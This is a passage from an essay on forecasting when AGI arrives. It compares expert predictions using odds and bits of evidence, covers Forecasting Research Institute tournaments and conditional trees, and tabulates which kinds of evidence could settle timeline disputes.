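| Late 2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Converted to odds, Kokotajlo's figures rise by a factor of 9 over the first four stages, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. All three would therefore have read the same events as evidence of roughly the same strength. They disagreed mostly about how likely AGI by 2027 was to begin with, and their starting estimates were so far apart that it would have taken a lot of shared evidence to bring them together.

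The fifth stage looked like the sharpest test in the exercise mostly because of an ambiguity in one sentence. It multiplied Erdil's odds by about 44 and the others' by only about 2. But when Cotra questioned Erdil's 95%, he said he had understood the AI to be running the whole company. If it did only the research, he said, he might raise his 30% slightly or not at all.

After the dialogue, Kokotajlo and Erdil found a more precise test over dinner. Kokotajlo had many ideas for machine-learning experiments but couldn't program. They asked when AI assistants could build and run most of those experiments for him, while he designed them and interpreted the results. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within fifteen. Each agreed to move towards the other's view if the result after four years contradicted his own. This question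 is much better than the scenario because it concerns one task, has a deadline, and the two men gave opposite answers to it.

Kokotajlo looks close to winning it a year early. In the two 2026 tests of AI-run research described above, the agents could do the engineering but failed at the parts he had reserved for himself. Erdil's dates have also moved much earlier. In 2023 he put the automation of remote jobs around 2063, and by November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040.

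The typical future he described in the dialogue has also matched events poorly. He imagined a gold medal at the olympiad in about five years, and it took less than two. He expected individual AI companies to earn about $30 billion annually after ten years, but a reviewer commenting under the dialogue in early 2025 calculated that OpenAI was on course to do so in 2026. The reviewer also thought Kokotajlo's scenario had been too aggressive about 2024, though not by a huge amount. Kokotajlo replied that he had written it as a thought experiment, about a year ahead of his real median.

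Cotra's errors went in both directions. She had funded new tests of AI agents on tasks lasting up to a few hours, and expected models to take two to three years to exhaust them. By early 2025, it looked as if models would need half that time. But she had also expected AI assistants to book flights and do the shopping before AI could do hour-long programming tasks, and the programming came first. Whether she seems too cautious or too bold therefore depends on whether we score her on programming or on consumer products.

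### Organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has tried more systematically to find questions that could settle disagreements. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposite views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the risk at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The same method would work for disputes about timelines.

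The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs as much as possible. One of the best they found could be expected to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

A small effect would be expected because the two groups' forecasts are so far apart. In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 0.12% is about 1 to 830, which differ by a factor of about 200, or 7.7 bits. A sceptic would need to see about eight independent events, each twice as likely if the concerned group was right, to reach that group's forecast. By comparison, Erdil and Kokotajlo were 4 bits apart on AGI by 2027.

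The institute also uses conditional trees to look for informative questions. Forecasters list near-term events, estimate how likely each one is, and then estimate the probability of the final outcome on every branch. A question is more informative the further its answer is expected to move the final estimate. For example, suppose a forecaster starts at 20%, and an event with a 10% chance would raise her estimate to 38% if it happened and lower it to 18% if it didn't. Her estimate would move by 3.6 points on average. An event with a 50% chance that would move her to either 23% or 17% gives an average of 3 points. The question about the unlikely event is only slightly more informative, even though the event could move her estimate much further.

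A third approach is to question the same experts repeatedly, as the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does. Its questions have deadlines, so each expert builds up a track record. One-off surveys can't produce such records, and their answers can depend heavily on wording. In a survey that Yudkowsky cites in his 2017 essay, researchers predicted that machines would outperform people at all work in 121 years when the question mentioned occupations, and in 44 years when it mentioned tasks.

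Early results from the 2022 tournament counted against the forecasters who had expected slow progress. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given only 9.7% to the benchmark results that later occurred. A rival who had given those results 50% would have scored 2.4 bits better under a logarithmic scoring rule. Counting that advantage again for every benchmark would overstate the evidence, because the same few models set most of the records. The superforecasters' low probabilities for transformative AI rested largely on doubts about its economic effects, which benchmarks don't measure.

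### What each kind of evidence can decide

Bets on the economy do test those doubts. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person win if it doesn't. The bettors measure the rise from the previous peak, to exclude rebounds from recessions, and include only humans in the population. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so each side would break even on average if the probability of such growth were 20%. The bet therefore suggests that MacAskill's side puts the probability above 20% and Moll's side puts it below, but not how far above or below.

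The bet could still separate forecasters who give precise numbers. If one gives such growth a 40% chance and another gives it 5%, growth would favour the bolder forecast by 8 to 1, and its absence would favour the cautious one by about 1.6 to 1. But economic evidence arrives late. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a similar wager that runs until the end of 2044. Growth can also be a poor guide to when AGI arrives, since AGI may come years before growth reaches 15%.

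The table sorts the main kinds of evidence roughly by how soon they become available.

| Kind of evidence | What it can decide | An observation that would favour one side | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | When a given amount of compute becomes affordable | The largest training run of 2029 costs less than $2 billion | Later dates |
| Capability trends | Whether AI is gaining the abilities that jobs require | An AI learns an unfamiliar job from the same instruction and practice as a new employee | Earlier dates |
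| Research speed-up | Whether AI can accelerate its own development | A company runs ten times as many AI researchers on the same computers, and its methods improve no faster | Later dates |
| Economic effects | Whether AI transforms the economy, and how quickly | US output per person rises 15% in a year before 2034 | Earlier dates |
| Arrival | Which distribution over dates was better | AI can do essentially all remote work by 2031 | Earlier dates |

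Inputs are the easiest to measure, and measurements have already shown that some of Cotra's growth rates were too low. But they can't show how much compute transformative AI requires. Cheap training runs in 2029 would imply later dates for every forecast based on compute, whether or not it uses biology.

Capability trends bear more directly on the question, but most available measurements cover tasks that a computer can score. The example in the table instead tests the transfer that Erdil and Cotra thought was missing. It would also be harder to pass by a shortcut if the employer chose the job after the developers finished training the model.

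Research speed-up looks like the most useful of the five tests before AI arrives, because Erdil's disagreement with Kokotajlo and his colleagues depends heavily on whether a shortage of computers will hold AI researchers back. Suppose the result in the table has an 80% chance of occurring if Erdil is right about the bottleneck and a 20% chance if he is wrong. That result would then favour him by 4 to 1, which is nearly as strong as Ben's 5 to 1 from the arrival of AI. A company could have the answer within a year, but only AI companies can run the experiment, and they may keep the results private, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

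METR's study could have been a good test on its own. Its result was very unlikely under Kokotajlo's August model, but judging whether it also counts against Erdil, and by how much, would require the probability he gave that result in August.
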